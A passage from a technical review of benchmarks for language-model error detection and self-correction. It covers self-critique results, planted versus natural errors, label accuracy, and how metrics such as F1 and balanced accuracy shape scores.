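CriticBench scores a critique by its verdict, but a model can give the right verdict for a bad reason. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people read critiques from CriticBench and found that 32% of those with the right verdict were low quality. RealCritic therefore ignores the verdict. The model writes a critique and a corrected solution, and the critique gets credit only if the corrected final answer is right.

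The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to problems from eight collections, five of mathematics problems and three of multiple-choice questions. Half of the solutions are correct, so a model that changed none of them would score 50%. In a second test, each model critiques its own solutions instead. All figures are the percentage of final answers that are correct.

| | Own first answers | After critiquing its own answers | After critiquing other models' solutions |
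|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Tang and colleagues emphasise that o1-mini was the only one of six models to improve its own answers, but the improvement is doubtful. On ARC, a set of school science questions, o1-mini's first answers scored 68%, while the other five models all scored at least 87%. On a set of college mathematics problems, it scored 20%, half the others' score. After self-critique, it scored about the same as they did on both sets. A reasoning model is unlikely to be that bad at easy science questions, so many of its first answers may have been in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Without those two sets, o1-mini's average falls by about 3 points after self-critique instead of rising by 3.

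Accuracy fell most on multiple-choice questions. On science questions from the exam collection MMLU, GPT-4o scored 37% after critiquing other models' solutions, 13 points lower than if it had left them unchanged.

Scoring by the final answer avoids the problems of text similarity, which can penalise a correct clinical repair for its wording. However, a model can ignore the given solution and solve the problem again. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to discourage this, but a right answer still doesn't prove that the critique was good. The method also needs questions with a single checkable answer. *RefineBench* (2025) uses checklists instead, so that it can include open-ended tasks.

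Whether correction works also depends heavily on the method. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) applied several published methods to the same models. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, changed DeepSeek-V3's scores on six tests by between −0.6 and +19.8 points. A version of Reflexion, in which the model writes reflections on its earlier attempts, lowered all six scores, by up to 25 points.

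Some of the large gains in that study should be read with the same caution as o1-mini's. With a method that looks up evidence, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 9.7% to 34.6% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a first score of 9.7% suggests that the answers had a problem other than a lack of knowledge.

A separate critique may help small models most. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding one before each revision raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on 500 competition problems from 55.6% to 58.0%.

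### Why models overlook their own errors

Models can fail to correct an error that they are perfectly able to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two ways, either in the user's message or as part of the model's own answer. One model left its own statement that 1 + 1 is 3 uncorrected, but corrected the statement when it came from the user. Tsui calls this difference the blind spot and measures it as

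blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when it has to correct its own error rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%.

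Tsui traces the problem to training data. Words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", are almost absent from the usual training examples for chatbots but common in those for reasoning models. Training on about 5,300 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

These figures come from errors that Tsui inserted, which the models mostly knew enough to correct. When Tsui showed models errors they had made naturally, as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. The blind spot therefore explains only a small part of why models miss their natural errors.

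Better error detection doesn't automatically lead to correction. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a model's internal activity can indicate an error that its text doesn't. They trained a simple classifier on this activity to tell right reasoning traces from wrong ones. Given one of each, it ranked the right trace higher 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that used only the text. The models' stated confidence was almost as high for wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). However, Yuan and colleagues could not use the internal signal to fix the errors.

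### Locating errors in separate thoughts

Samanta and colleagues designed a method, Thought-ICS, to help models locate their own errors. The model writes one complete thought at a time, and a program numbers the thoughts. If a check finds that the answer is wrong, the model identifies the first faulty thought, and the program deletes that thought and everything after it. The model then continues from the remaining thoughts, much as PaLM 2 did in the backtracking experiment, except that here the model has to locate the error itself.

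The researchers tested Thought-ICS on eight open models, from 3 to 120 billion parameters, using six collections of problems. When they used an answer key to check the models' answers, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20% to 40%. Huang and colleagues objected to this kind of help, but the Thought-ICS researchers used it deliberately, to test locating and fixing errors separately from checking answers. A version with ordinary, unnumbered reasoning improved less with the same help.

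The numbered thoughts seem to make errors easier to locate. With them, 60% to 80% of restarts came early enough to remove the first error, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary reasoning. Restarts that removed the first error were two to four times as likely to lead to a right answer as those that did not. The reference locations for the errors are uncertain because they came from three other models, which all selected the same step in only 51% of cases.

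Without the answer key, the method did more harm than good. The models flagged 68% of their wrong answers but also a third of their right ones. They fixed 6.2% of the wrong answers and spoiled 10.9% of the right ones, so the method would raise accuracy only for a model that started below about 36%. Requiring nine verdicts to agree reduced the number of right answers spoiled, but it reduced the number of wrong answers fixed almost as much.

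Some runs ended because the model flagged an answer but couldn't find a faulty thought, and others because it ran out of attempts. The model had changed 51% of right answers to wrong ones in the first group and 77% in the second. Samanta and colleagues therefore went back to the first answer whenever a run ended in either way. With this rule, the method improved accuracy overall and beat Self-Refine on every model except the smallest. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether this is genuine correction or just a well-organised way of trying again.

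### Recovery in reasoning models

Reasoning models often correct themselves while still working on a problem. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata disrupted the reasoning of nine open models partway through. They used 600 olympiad, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine models had already solved.

The researchers interrupted each reasoning trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Three were misleading: a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. Two were noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, and two were harmless, such as a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. The model then continued from the altered trace eight times, and the researchers counted the model as robust if at least five of the eight answers were right.

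The models recovered almost every time, except for the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The strongest solved more than 99% of the problems even after five wrong steps in a row. In one maths problem, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model immediately rejected the rule and returned to the equation in the problem. Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. QwQ-32B recovered from 97% of the disrupted traces that the smallest model had started, while the smallest model recovered from only 67% of those that QwQ-32B had started.

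Expressions of doubt seem to be part of how the models recover. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after a disruption. Paraphrasing, which removed many of these expressions, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the false statements. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step improved robustness by less than a percentage point, probably because these models already express doubt about such steps.

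Recovery also takes more reasoning. A false fact made the rest of the reasoning 11% to 66% longer in eight of the models, and nearly five times as long in the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

These high recovery rates apply to errors planted in sound reasoning about problems the models could already solve. Models recover much less often from their own failures. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models reached the right answer after 40.8% of detected failures on competition mathematics problems, compared with 17.8% for models without extended reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, reasoning models recovered from only 16.8%. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the models without extended reasoning recovered more often.

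## Are the labels right, and do the mistakes resemble real ones?

Reasoning models differ in how well they recover from inserted errors and from their own failures. This casts some doubt on benchmarks built from inserted errors, because a detector that finds those may still miss the mistakes models make on their own. Natural errors avoid this problem, but someone has to find and label each one, and the labels may be wrong.

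### Planted against natural errors

Kamoi and colleagues reject planted errors as unrealistic, while Laban and colleagues defend small edits because the labels are cheap and annotators agree on them. Laban and colleagues also cite a study of summaries in which it took ten or more crowd workers to reach some level of consensus. Both can be right, since labels can be cheap and reliable even when the errors are unlike real ones. *Tricky²* (2026) used GPT-5 to add bugs to human-written programs that were already faulty. It concedes that natural model errors would be more realistic but says not enough of them could be collected.

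*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) provides the most direct test of the same detector on both a model's own errors and planted ones. GPT-5.1 answered 1,534 questions by writing database queries, and a set of automatic checks determined whether each answer was shown, shown with a warning, or withheld. To test the checks, Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in answers labelled correct, 60 of each kind. If an error changed the query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer to match.

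The table shows four of the eight kinds, with all figures in per cent. A withheld answer counts as flagged, and the balanced accuracies are calculated from the other two columns.

| Errors | Faulty answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong number in the text | 100.0 | 40.0 | 80.0 |
| Planted: wrong time window | 90.0 | 41.7 | 74.2 |
| Planted: wrong aggregate | 75.0 | 38.3 | 68.3 |
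| Planted: only part of the question answered | 70.0 | 33.3 | 68.3 |
| Natural: GPT-5.1's own wrong answers | 43.7 | 35.7 | 54.0 |

The checks caught at least 70% of every kind of planted error, but on natural errors they were barely better than guessing.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of errors. Venkat and Anjali planted the failures that the checks were meant to catch, and GPT-5.1 rarely makes some of them, such as naming a table that doesn't exist. A more typical mistake is a valid query that answers the wrong question. In one of their examples, a query counts the sites whose location column names a certain state and returns 2 instead of 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The table exists and the query counts the matching rows correctly, so a mechanical check finds nothing wrong. The labels for the natural errors are also less certain, since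 GPT-5.4 decided which answers were wrong.

Planted errors aren't always easier to find than natural ones. Wang and colleagues report results for four models on both 400 grade-school solutions from ProcessBench, which contain natural errors, and 450 medical traces, half of them with a planted error. When given whole traces, Qwen2.5-72B located 66% of the natural errors and 27% of the planted ones, while Llama 3.3 70B located 69% and 12%. The difference in subject probably explains much of this gap. The unaltered medical traces count as correct, but DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted only a third of them, so some may contain unlabelled mistakes.

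A clean comparison of planted and natural errors would use the same texts for both, with the same kinds of error in the same proportions. Nobody seems to have published one for these benchmarks. Until somebody does, a score on planted errors is best read as a score on those kinds of error only.

Planted errors can look real and still differ from the errors people make. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 faulty programs written by models for students' work. They also rated the models' errors as more plausible than real students' errors (4.27 against 3.78). But the models mostly made mistakes with a single cause, and 46% of them were errors in a logical condition. The students' errors were more varied and harder to attribute to one misunderstanding.

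Even planted errors that closely match natural ones may not be a good substitute for them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used a program to insert arithmetic slips into multiplication problems. The program reproduced nearly all of a model's own mistakes exactly when given 10,000 tries at each point where the model had gone wrong, but training on the inserted slips still did not teach models to correct themselves. One reason may be that the apparent author of an error matters as well as its content, since Tsui found that models correct a user's error but overlook the same error in their own answer.

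### The cost of high agreement

Benchmark builders often raise agreement by discarding items that annotators dispute. ProcessBench lost about 30% of its solutions this way, SummEdits about 6% and ReaLMistake 3.8%. Zhao and colleagues had two models label the AudioProcessBench traces first, and discarded traces with unreliable model labels before people annotated the rest. Such filtering makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but leaves too few of the cases that careful readers find hard to judge.

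Yeadon and colleagues kept disputed physics traces, so we can estimate the effect of dropping them. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, and two models debated the labels for all of them. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. On average, the eight detectors located the error in 26% of all the faulty traces, but in 38% of the 19 traces where the physicists, the models and the final label all named the same step. Using only those 19 traces would have raised the detectors' average score by almost half, although 19 traces are too few for a precise estimate.

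The opposite policy, keeping only the items that models get wrong, can fill a benchmark with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this problem in image benchmarks, where a model that gives the right answer to a mislabelled image appears to fail. On images selected this way, 36 models averaged 22% accuracy, and about half of their apparent errors were on mislabelled images. Text benchmarks that select items on which detectors disagree, as FaithBench does, run a similar risk.

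Kamoi and colleagues suggest that a benchmark could keep ambiguous items by collecting several people's judgements of each and averaging them. The annotators would have to be representative of the public, which is difficult and expensive, and a detector that gives yes-or-no verdicts would need a new scoring rule.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

An error can begin at one step and become visible only at a later one. In *Why Stop at One Error?* (2025), for example, a bug planted on one line of code can make the program crash on a later line.

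Take an invented problem about a farmer who has 10 animals, all rabbits or hens, with 28 legs between them.

1. Let x be the number of rabbits, so there are 10 − x hens.
2. Counting legs gives 4(10 − x) + 2x = 28.
3. Therefore x = 6.
4. There are 6 rabbits and 4 hens.
5. Check: 6 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 32 legs.

Step 2 assigns four legs to each hen and two to each rabbit. The equation looks reasonable to a reader who has forgotten what x means, and the algebra in step 3 is valid. The mistake becomes obvious only in step 5, where the total isn't 28. The correct label is 2, and a detector that outputs 5 gets no credit.

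Wang and colleagues call these two places the origin and the exposure of an error. Their example is a medical trace about a 10-year-old boy with recent-onset diabetes. Step 2 commits too early to an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 plausibly describe the immune system's role, and step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells". A method that checks steps in order flagged step 5, but the label is step 2, where the error was planted.

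The example also shows how debatable such labels can be. Step 5 is false regardless of step 2, because beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug that increases urine output. The detector that flagged step 5 found a real error, arguably the most obvious one in the trace, but exact-match scoring gives it zero, the same score as a detector that accepted the whole trace.

Wang and colleagues trace errors back to their origin by checking each step in two directions, asking whether it follows from the earlier steps and whether the next step can follow from it. If the answers conflict, the method examines that part of the trace in smaller pieces. It then lists up to five possible origins, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. On short problems in an arithmetic task of adjustable length, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.4% with this method and 99.4% with one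 that only checks forward. On the longest problems, it scored 56.5% with the two-way method and 46.6% with the forward-only one. This fits the idea that errors are more likely to spread unnoticed in a long trace.

Yeadon and colleagues measured where detectors place their flags in faulty traces. On average, the detectors flagged the right step in 26% of these traces, a later step in 21% and an earlier step in 15%, and flagged nothing in the other 38%. The late flags are consistent with detectors responding to the step where an error becomes apparent rather than the step where it was made, though some may mark a separate, later mistake.

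A more forgiving score might seem to solve the problem. When Yeadon and colleagues also accepted flags one step away from the label, the average score rose from 26% to 37%. But placing the same flags at random would also have scored much higher, about 21% instead of 8%. They corrected for this with

skill = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gave 0.20 under both rules. The detectors were not narrowly missing the right step any more often than chance would predict.

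Annotators also often disagree about exactly where an error occurs. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators labelled 18 traces. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step and 64% to within one step. They disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an idea and then drops it. An exact-match score on such traces partly measures whether a detector shares the annotators' conventions.

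Short traces with planted errors are much easier for people to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* tested 50 volunteers recruited in university classes on GPT-5's solutions to fairly simple problems, which averaged fewer than four steps. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the volunteers located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct traces. When the model wrote a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%, though they liked this format best. A trace's layout may therefore affect the quality of its labels, which matters for benchmarks such as ProcessBench, where a model redrew the divisions between steps.

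### How many labels are wrong?

No independent relabelling of ProcessBench, MEDEC or BIG-Bench Mistake seems to have been published. The only evidence is indirect, such as the 17 or more arithmetic traces in BIG-Bench Mistake that have a wrong final answer but no labelled mistake. Audits of similar datasets have found anything from a few per cent of labels wrong to about a third:

- **Summaries and factual claims.** The audits already described, by Seo's team and by Laban and colleagues, each found at least 6% of labels wrong.
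- **Reasoning answers.** In *HALT* (2026), a reviewer informally checked samples from CriticBench and agreed with about 90% of the labels.
- **Physics questions.** Yeadon and colleagues took their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection meant to challenge the strongest models. Of the 99 they examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.
- **Database queries.** *SALUS* (2026) found 68 errors in a random sample of 200 benchmark items. A corrected release of the benchmark left 47 of them unchanged.

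The physics and database audits mostly concern reference answers rather than error labels, but a wrong reference answer can lead to a wrong label. The annotators of BIG-Bench Mistake and ProcessBench could see reference answers, and a wrong one could lead them to mark a correct step as an error.

The damage to a score depends on how good the detector is. Suppose a detector gives the right yes-or-no verdict with probability a, and a share e of the labels is wrong. If its mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, its measured accuracy is

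a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 7% of labels are wrong, a detector that is really 70% accurate scores 67.2%, and one that is really 95% accurate scores 88.7%. More than half of the second detector's apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. Wrong labels therefore lower the best detectors' scores the most, and they shrink the measured gaps between detectors. These figures are only a rough guide if difficult items are mislabelled more often, as seems likely.

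### Old mistakes and public answers

Models from 2024 or earlier, such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo, produced most of the errors in these benchmarks, and those models are now outdated. This is less of a problem for MEDEC because people inserted its errors, although medical advice can also go out of date.

Newer models make different mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and classified the errors in the 24 traces that reached the right answer despite a false step. In eight, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. Finding such errors requires close reading, while many of PaLM 2's mistakes are as obvious as a missing word.

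Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied errors in wrong solutions by two other recent models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They turned each of 3,197 errors into a short standalone question and put it four times to the model that made the error. For 84% of the errors, the model answered correctly at least three times. Most of the errors therefore look like slips rather than gaps in knowledge, unless the standalone questions were easier than the original steps.

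A detector that does well on errors from older models may do badly on errors from newer ones. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, did badly on Hard2Verify, whose solutions come from stronger models than the ones used for ProcessBench.

Old benchmarks have also had more time to enter training data. SummEdits is public, and ReaLMistake is available online with its labels and the outputs of the detectors that Kamoi and colleagues tested. A model might have memorised the labels, or only the answers to the underlying problems, many of which come from popular collections such as GSM8K and MATH. Memorisation might explain the gap between MEDEC's public and private texts, but there are other possible explanations.

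An experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, though designed for another purpose, suggests how a memorised answer could affect error detection. They ran the detectors first without the reference answer and then with an answer described as known to be correct. Average balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 80%. Recall rose by 30 percentage points on traces with wrong final answers, but showed no sign of improvement on traces with a false step and a right final answer. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 89%, higher than every detector working without the answer, but it could not have located any errors.

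If memorised answers affect detectors in much the same way as being given the reference answer, contamination would inflate detection scores most on traces with wrong answers. It would probably inflate localisation scores less. When detectors were given the reference answer, the share of errors they located rose from 26% to 38%, and more of their flags came too late.

### Can models supply the labels?

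Expert labelling is slow, so researchers increasingly use models instead. Li and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra locate all 3,197 errors without seeing the reference answers. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked 48 of the locations and confirmed 42. Given sampling error alone, the confirmation rate for the full set could be anywhere from roughly 75% to 94%.

The audit can't show how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed, and because every trace had a wrong final answer, there was normally an error to find. The more basic weakness is that both models come from the same developer and may miss the same kinds of error, in which case the second would approve the first one's mistakes. There are signs of this elsewhere. For example, GPT-6.1 failed to expose most of its own errors when it repeated a task. Li and colleagues don't report a human check.

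They do offer some evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Where a model tended to repeat an error, they replaced the faulty step with GPT-6 Astra's repair and let the model continue. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3.8-27B then reached the right answer in 41% of cases, compared with 17% when it restarted from the same point without the repair. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the figures were 27% and 5%. Such gains would be unlikely if the marked steps had been harmless. However, the gains come from only 41 and 22 cases respectively, and the repair may have passed on some of the stronger model's knowledge. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the repairs made little difference.

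In other fields, people who checked automated judgments have mostly agreed with them. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for verifying claims in peer reviews, automated labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used models to judge suspicious answer keys in cybersecurity tests, and people confirmed 46 of the 50 model decisions they checked.

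For AudioProcessBench, Zhao and colleagues had two people review 200 traces on which both model annotators agreed. The reviewers gave the same error position more than 95% of the time. This measures their agreement with each other, so it is only indirect evidence that the models were right.

These tasks mostly require judging a claim, an answer or a fairly clear step, which is easier than locating the first error in a difficult argument. In the physics study, the physicists' labels matched those from the debate between models in 79% of traces on whether there was an error. When both identified a step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. The physicists often disagreed with one another too, so these mismatches were not necessarily mistakes by the models.

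Labels from models can also change with the setup. Venkat and Anjali lost their original labelling program and rebuilt it. When run on the same answers, the rebuilt version relabelled 114 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, which raised GPT-5.1's measured accuracy from 73% to 83%. Two human annotators agreed with the new labels on all ten answers they checked, but ten are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong.

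Math-Shepherd labels each step by how often it leads to the right final answer, which is cheaper than human labeling. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that these labels match human labels poorly, even with more samples or a stronger model.

Giving a model annotator the reference answer helps only if the answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 traces with wrong conclusions and told seven detectors that each trace's conclusion was known to be correct. The share of traces flagged was 39 percentage points lower than when the detectors were given no answer. Claude Fable 5's share fell from 83% to 19%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84% to 27%. In 177 cases a detector had located the exact error when given no answer, but in 98 of these it accepted the trace as sound when told the conclusion was correct.

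Conversely, when the detectors were given a wrong reference answer that contradicted a correct trace, they flagged 58 percentage points more of these traces than when they were given the true answer. In 83% of the new false alarms, they marked a specific step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. In the collection these questions came from, 16 of 99 reference answers were faulty, so a model annotator could report nonexistent errors like these even if nobody had tampered with the data.

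## Can scores from different benchmarks be compared?

Even with perfect labels, scores from different benchmarks would not mean the same thing. GPT-4 scored a balanced accuracy of 82 on SummEdits, an ordinary accuracy of 66 on MEDEC and an F1 of 13 on one task in ReaLMistake. The three test sets also contain different shares of faulty texts. Applying a scoring rule to verdicts that carry no information is one way to see how much the rule contributes to a score.

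### What a useless detector scores

Take a detector that reports an error in every text without reading it. If a share e of the texts is faulty, its recall is 1 and its precision is e, so

F1 = 2e / (1 + e)

In ReaLMistake, about 62% of GPT-4's answers and 80% of Llama 2's are faulty, so the detector's F1 would be:

2 × 0.62 / 1.62 ≈ 77%

2 × 0.80 / 1.80 ≈ 89%

For BIG-Bench Mistake, Tyen and colleagues used a weighted F1 to measure how well a model's flags predict wrong final answers, which 85% of the traces have. The useless detector's F1 is 91.9 on wrong answers and 0 on right ones, because it never predicts a right one. Weighting the two by how common they are gives

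0.85 × 91.9 + 0.15 × 0 ≈ 78

A detector that flags every text as wrong has an accuracy of 51% on MEDEC, where 475 of the 925 notes contain errors. On SummEdits, its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% recall and 0% specificity. On ProcessBench, it scores 0, because the score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, and the latter is 0.

The opposite detector never reports an error. It gets credit for every error-free text, even on localisation tasks.

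| Score | Always flags | Never flags |
|---|---|---|
| ReaLMistake F1, GPT-4's answers | 77 | 0 |
| ReaLMistake F1, Llama 2's answers | 89 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench Mistake, weighted F1 for final answers | 78 | 4 |
| BIG-Bench Mistake, localisation in word sorting | Depends on the step it names | 11.3 |
| BIG-Bench Mistake, localisation in logical deduction | Depends on the step it names | 2.0 |
| MEDEC, flag accuracy | 51 | 49 |
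| MEDEC, sentence accuracy | Depends on the sentence it names | 49 |
| SummEdits, balanced accuracy | 50 | 50 |
| ProcessBench F1 | 0 | 0 |

Many published scores are lower than the score from flagging every answer. Of the 72 F1 scores that Kamoi and colleagues report for models on ReaLMistake, only one is higher: GPT-4-0125 scored 90.8 on Llama 2's maths problems. Their random baseline is easier to beat because it flags answers only as often as errors occur, which makes its F1 equal to the error rate, 62% to 81%. Flagging more answers at random raises F1 without adding any information. The human experts beat the always-flag score on all six sets of answers.

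On BIG-Bench Mistake, 40 of the 60 weighted F1 scores fall below 78. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 78.11 on shuffled objects with a prompt that asked for reasoning about each step. A detector that flags every trace as wrong would get exactly the same score, and with this prompt the model accepted none of the correct traces.

When it read whole traces, GPT-3.5-Turbo behaved more like a detector that never flags. Its localisation scores on word sorting and logical deduction were 11.33% and 2.00%, exactly what such a detector would get. The paper's appendix reports 100% accuracy on correct traces and 0% on faulty ones for both tasks. But it must have flagged a few traces, because its weighted F1 scores were 6.58 and 10.34 rather than the 3.9 for never flagging. Those scores are consistent with 4 flags in word sorting and 11 in logical deduction, all on faulty traces but at the wrong step. Its average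 localisation score over all five tasks was 10.4%, slightly below the 11.1% for never flagging.

On MEDEC, GPT-3.5's flag accuracy was 48.1%, lower than that of either useless detector. Four of the nine models tested by Ben Abacha and colleagues, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, had sentence scores below 48.6%, the score they would have got by calling every note correct.

No model scores below 50% overall on SummEdits, which is about what guessing would score, though several older models come close. On ProcessBench, a score of 0 is worse than guessing, since a detector that tossed a coin to decide whether a solution had an error, and then picked a step at random, would score higher. In one run on grade-school problems, Qwen2-7B scored 0 because it rejected every correct solution, even though it located 28% of the errors in the incorrect ones.

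### Converting one score into another

For yes-or-no verdicts, the other common scores follow from recall (r), specificity (s) and the error rate of the test set (e):

accuracy = e × r + (1 − e) × s

precision = e × r / (e × r + (1 − e) × (1 − s))

If a paper gives precision instead of specificity, the second formula can be turned around:

s = 1 − (e × r / (1 − e)) × (1 / precision − 1)

For example, GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4 than GPT-4-0125, caught 48.0% of the faulty maths problems by GPT-4 in ReaLMistake, with a precision of 94.4%. The error rate was 62.1%, so

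s = 1 − (0.621 × 0.480 / 0.379) × (1 / 0.944 − 1) ≈ 95%

Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 72%.

MEDEC scores need almost no conversion. Close to half of the test items contain errors, so accuracy and balanced accuracy can differ by at most 1.4 points.

A localisation score cannot be converted exactly into a detection score, but it sets a minimum for one. A detector that names the right step has also detected the error, so its recall is at least the share of errors it locates. Averaging that share with specificity gives the lowest possible balanced accuracy for detection.

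### GPT-4 across the benchmarks

The last column of the table gives GPT-4's results on this common scale. Each converted score is an average over the benchmark's tasks, and all figures are percentages. Zheng and colleagues did not test GPT-4 on ProcessBench, so the last row shows the newer GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Version | Prompt | Published score | Balanced accuracy for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
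| SummEdits | GPT-4, 2023 | No examples | 82.4, balanced accuracy | 82 |
| MEDEC | GPT-4, 2024 | No examples | 65.7, accuracy | 64 to 67 |
| ReaLMistake, GPT-4's answers | GPT-4-0613 | Average of four, no examples | 12.7 to 63.1, F1 | 60 |
| ReaLMistake, GPT-4's answers | GPT-4-0125 | Average of four, no examples | 20.8 to 70.9, F1 | 61 |
| ReaLMistake, Llama 2's answers | GPT-4-0613 | Average of four, no examples | 38.8 to 88.7, F1 | 70 |
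| ReaLMistake, Llama 2's answers | GPT-4-0125 | Average of four, no examples | 68.5 to 90.8, F1 | 77 |
| BIG-Bench Mistake | GPT-4, 2023 | Whole trace, three examples | 39.8, localisation accuracy | At least 60 |
| BIG-Bench Mistake | GPT-4, 2023 | Step by step, three examples | 52.9, localisation accuracy | At least 64 |
| ProcessBench | GPT-4o | Whole solution | 61.9, ProcessBench F1 | At least 63 |

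The published scores range from 13 to 91, while the converted averages that are exact or nearly exact range from 60 to 82. Much of the apparent variation in GPT-4's ability came from the scoring rules. For instance, when GPT-4-0613 checked GPT-4's fact-checking answers, the same set of verdicts had a precision of 100%, a balanced accuracy of 53% and an F1 of 12.7%.

GPT-4-0125 averaged an F1 of 38 on GPT-4's answers and 78 on Llama 2's. Llama 2's answers are more often faulty, which raises F1, but this explains only about 2 of the 40 points. If the error rate for Llama 2's answers were cut to 62% and the detector's recall and specificity stayed the same, its F1 would still be about 76. The rest of the difference comes from the texts, since the detector caught a much larger share of Llama 2's errors. The same change in error rate would lower the F1 of a detector that flags everything by 12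 points.

Scores also depend on the subtask. On the same MEDEC notes, GPT-4's accuracy was 65.7% at detecting whether a note contained an error and 55.7% at identifying the sentence with the error. Papers don't always agree on which subtask a benchmark tests. *Mis-prompt* (2025), a benchmark about errors in users' requests, lists ReaLMistake and SummEdits as covering error identification as well as detection, although both score only a yes-or-no verdict. Kamoi and colleagues list BIG-Bench Mistake as a yes-or-no benchmark, although its main score requires models to identify the exact step with the error.

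Scores can still differ when the metric, subtask and prompt are all the same. GPT-4's balanced accuracy on SummEdits ranged from 71.1% on US legislation to 88.0% on earnings calls. Laban and colleagues also ran GPT-4 with a single prompt on two older summary benchmarks, where it scored 73.6% and 68.4%, though faulty labels partly explain these lower scores.

The prompt can affect scores as much as the choice of benchmark. On the simple FactCC sentences, GPT-4 averaged 91.3% with plain instructions and 66.3% when Laban and colleagues told it to act as a journalist checking facts before publication. That 25-point gap is wider than the gap between GPT-4's best and worst converted averages in the table. But on MEDEC, adding a worked example changed GPT-4's flag accuracy by only half a point.

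### Too few flags or too many

Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a detector tends to miss errors or to flag correct text. On ReaLMistake's fact-checking and answerability tasks, GPT-4-0125 flagged about 12% of GPT-4's faulty answers and passed at least 97% of the correct ones. On MEDEC, o1-preview flagged 95% of the faulty notes but passed 38% of the correct ones.

The MEDEC prompt casts the model as a skilled doctor, instructs it to check every sentence, and states that the text "is either correct or contains one error". This wording could suggest that errors are common and lead a model to report one even when the text is correct.

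However, every model received this prompt, and the share of notes they flagged varied widely. o1-preview flagged 79% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43%. GPT-3.5 probably flagged very few, since its flag and sentence scores differ by a single note and both are close to what a model would score by never flagging. The prompt may have encouraged o1-preview to flag notes, but it can't fully explain why o1-preview flagged so many.

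Results for a newer model also suggest that the prompt is not the main reason false-positive rates differ. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 28% for GPT-4.1 on MEDEC with no examples in the prompt, compared with 62% for o1-preview. Adding ten examples lowered GPT-4.1's rate only modestly.

Instructions can have the opposite of their intended effect. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) asked models to be more lenient when marking errors in summaries and showed them an example of an error-free summary, but the models marked more errors than before.

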